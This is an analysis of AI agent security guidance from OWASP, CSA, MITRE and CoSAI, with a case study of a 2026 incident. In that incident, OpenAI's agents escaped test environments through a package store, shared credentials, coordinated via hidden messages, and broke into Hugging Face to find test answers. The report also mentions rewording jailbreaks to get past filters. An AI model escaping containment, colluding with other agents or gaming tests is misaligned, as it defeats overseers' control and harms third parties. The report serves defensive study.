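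CSA finished its post-mortem about a month before OpenAI published its technical report, so it couldn't have known that OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs weeks before the break-in. CSA acknowledged this limit and called the document "initial". Most of the checklist still looks right, which suggests that a group can give useful advice with incomplete facts if it sticks to measures that would help in many situations.

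CSA also publishes research notes written with the help of AI, which carry a notice that they haven't passed its official review. These notes can alert readers to a new attack long before a working group could meet. But people who find a note through a search may see CSA's name, miss the notice and copy an invented detail into a company policy. In its briefing on Hugging Face, CSA told companies to prepare for "hallucinated artifacts" and to filter them out before they reach an analyst. AI-written advice needs a similar check, so the notes are best used as leads to verify against the original disclosure. CSA could make them safer by withdrawing each note after a few months unless a specialist has reviewed it.

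### How do the groups learn about new attacks?

OWASP's volunteers publish their incident round-ups about once a quarter. They collect cases from online sources and from people who report them directly, through a form or a Slack channel. For each case, OWASP aims to describe the damage, how the attack worked, the relevant entries in the Top 10 and possible countermeasures. The edition for early 2026, which covers 1 January to 11 April, isn't meant to be exhaustive, and the volunteers can only include what someone has made public or chosen to tell them. They also mix real crimes with researchers' demonstrations, which is fine for learning about techniques but unsuitable for estimating how often attacks happen. (OWASP used a different and much larger collection of reports for its 2026 ranking.)

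MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, takes a stricter approach with ATLAS, which organises known attack techniques by the attacker's goal. MITRE also runs a scheme for organisations to share anonymised accounts of incidents. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that ATLAS relies on documented attacks, not forward-looking scenarios, and doesn't prescribe controls. Cisco was promoting its own framework, but the description is fair. Relying on documented attacks keeps speculation out of ATLAS, but it also means its users get no warning of a new type of attack until one has been documented.

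CSA has gained a small role in the system that tracks software flaws. Under the CVE programme, authorised organisations give each publicly known vulnerability an identifier, so that suppliers, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. CSA became one of those organisations in April 2026, but Virtualization Review reported that its authority initially covers only flaws in CSA's own software tools, not flaws in other organisations' agents. CSA also has a larger plan for an "AI Risk Observatory", which would work with existing CVE authorities to coordinate reports of flaws in agents and add detail to them. If it succeeds, people who write guidance would have a steadier supply of evidence than volunteers can get from news stories.

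All these channels depend on a company deciding to disclose what it knows. In late May 2026, a team inside OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. Volunteers could have used that information to write a warning in June, but they learned about it only when OpenAI published its findings after the break-in. The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed a confidential reporting scheme for this kind of near miss.

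### What have researchers measured?

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), a response to the US government's request for information, is the broadest study of these documents. It scored 16 frameworks on their coverage of 193 threats to systems of several agents. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, with 65.3% coverage, but addressed only 14.5% of the threats directly. Coverage was weakest for non-determinism (a model's tendency to behave differently on different runs) and data leakage.

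The scores deserve caution. The researchers used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, which one specialist reviewed for plausibility. They deliberately looked for dangers that earlier publications had not covered, so any older framework would score badly. The abstract also states that no framework covers the majority of any category, which contradicts one framework's score of 65.3% across all the threats unless the two statements define coverage differently. The scores also measure only whether a document mentions the listed dangers, not whether its advice prevents them.

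Maiorano's *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, the laboratory test of four simulated LLM services, comes closer to measuring prevention. The test used an automated scanner to look for weaknesses in five of OWASP's ten categories.

| Defences on the simulated service | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A filter that refuses suspicious requests | 25 |
| Limits on usage and choice of model | 6 |
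| Both, plus a login for the agent's tools and removal of private data | 0 |

Only the full set of defences eliminated excessive agency, because nothing less stopped the scanner from reaching the agent's tools. This fits OWASP's advice to restrict what an agent can do as well as screen its inputs.

The usage limits are less effective than the other figures suggest. On the third service, the limit on requests per second stopped the scanner before it reached the step that would have leaked private data, but an attacker willing to wait between requests might still have got the data. When Maiorano had another model reword the attacks, the share that the filter blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 for attempts to extract the system prompt.

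These services were simple programs that gave fixed responses, so the study shows which defence stopped which scripted attack, but not whether a company that adopts OWASP's advice will have fewer incidents.

In a more realistic comparison published after the break-in, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise systems outside their task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software instead of the lighter test setup. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose models caused the incident. They also don't clearly support the community guides, because much of the improvement may come from telling the model how to behave, while the guides recommend measures that still work when the model ignores its instructions.

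### A study that could settle the question

An experiment to test the guidance itself wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could ask teams of developers to build the same email assistant. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get OWASP's and CoSAI's documents and time to read them. The others would get a conventional guide to secure programming and the same amount of time. Skilled attackers who didn't know which guidance each team had read would then spend a fixed number of hours trying to compromise each assistant, changing their methods as they learned.

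The main result would be the share of assistants that send private data to a stranger when attacked. The researchers should also record how long each assistant took to build and how many ordinary requests it handled correctly, since an assistant that refuses to send any email is secure but useless.

The study would need more teams if the guidance makes less difference. If attackers beat 60% of the assistants built without the guidance and 35% of those built with it, about 62 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the guidance only cut the figure from 60% to 50%, the study would need nearly 400 teams in each group. The cost may explain why nobody seems to have run such a study, although the companies that sponsor these coalitions and communities could afford the smaller version.

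A company with many agents could run a cheaper trial of a single control by restricting the agents' permissions in a random order over several months and comparing harmful or blocked actions before and after each change. Comparing companies in CSA's registry with those outside it would be cheaper still but much less reliable, because careful companies are more likely to volunteer for an audit.

### The July 2026 break-in as a test case

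Without such a study, the break-in at Hugging Face is the most detailed public test of whether the guidance addressed a real failure. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents in closed test environments with access to an internal store of software packages. They used flaws in that store to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test.

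OpenAI had several chances to stop them. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders linked it to agents using the store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the store had failed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline, removed the credential that many agents had shared, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

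| What went wrong | Guidance in print by July 2026 | Was advice missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents shared one credential | OWASP's agentic list warned about identity and privilege abuse | No |
| A permitted service became a way out of the test environment | CSA's controls covered isolation and attempts to break out | Only in part; the flaws in the service were new |
| Staff let the test continue after an alert | CoSAI's framework included an immediate halt and tests of the off switch | No |
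| Agents turned a package store into a message board | OWASP covered insecure messages between agents | Mostly; the advice concerned channels that designers had intended |
| Hugging Face's software ran code from a malicious dataset | OWASP covered unsafe data from outside and unexpected code execution | No |
| Commercial AI models refused to help investigate | No clear match | Yes |

So the guidance covered several of the basic failures, but the companies had not fully followed it. OpenAI would struggle to claim it didn't know about the guidance, because it was a founding sponsor of CoSAI and a partner in CSA's AI initiative. It isn't publicly known whether its research staff ever consulted those groups' documents. They might have thought that advice on deploying agents didn't apply to an internal test, but giving each agent its own credential makes sense in either setting.

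Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes mostly conventional repairs to the company's own systems after an intrusion. The company closed the two routes by which a dataset could run code, replaced stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters. Because the intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend, the company also changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day. Volunteers and standards bodies were giving this sort of advice long before LLMs.

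The gaps in the guidance mostly concern what the agents did together. In the guides, trouble usually starts when an outsider gives an agent bad data or instructions, but nobody was attacking OpenAI in this case. The agents' training had rewarded them for higher scores, and many were stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A security engineer working through OWASP's agentic list might have considered "rogue agents", but would have had little reason to check whether the tasks had answers.

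A designer who used MAESTRO to look for connections between parts of the system might have noticed that agents in separate environments could all write to the same store. That would have been a success for the method, but someone would still have had to imagine that agents with no instruction to cooperate would use the store to share stolen credentials.

Outside specialists disagree about how far better controls would have helped. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security adviser Jessica Hebenstreit said the details showed that many controls that could have prevented the incident were missing. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the behaviour of advanced AI, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They concluded that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become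 more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and kept coordinating after they had found the answers.

The events of early July support both views. Removing the shared credential was good advice, and OpenAI followed it before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the agents found another way out within days. However, OpenAI could have stopped them without a new technique or a better guide if it had treated the June alert as serious and kept the tests switched off while it worked out what had happened.

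OpenAI now has a stricter rule for such decisions. Responders who receive an alert about a model's behaviour should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made with hindsight, and an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

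Hebenstreit criticised OpenAI for telling defenders to learn from the incident without giving them specific recommendations or funding a public group to write some. The 30-minute rule is specific enough for OWASP or CoSAI to adapt, though a small company with no night shift would need software that pauses the agent automatically.
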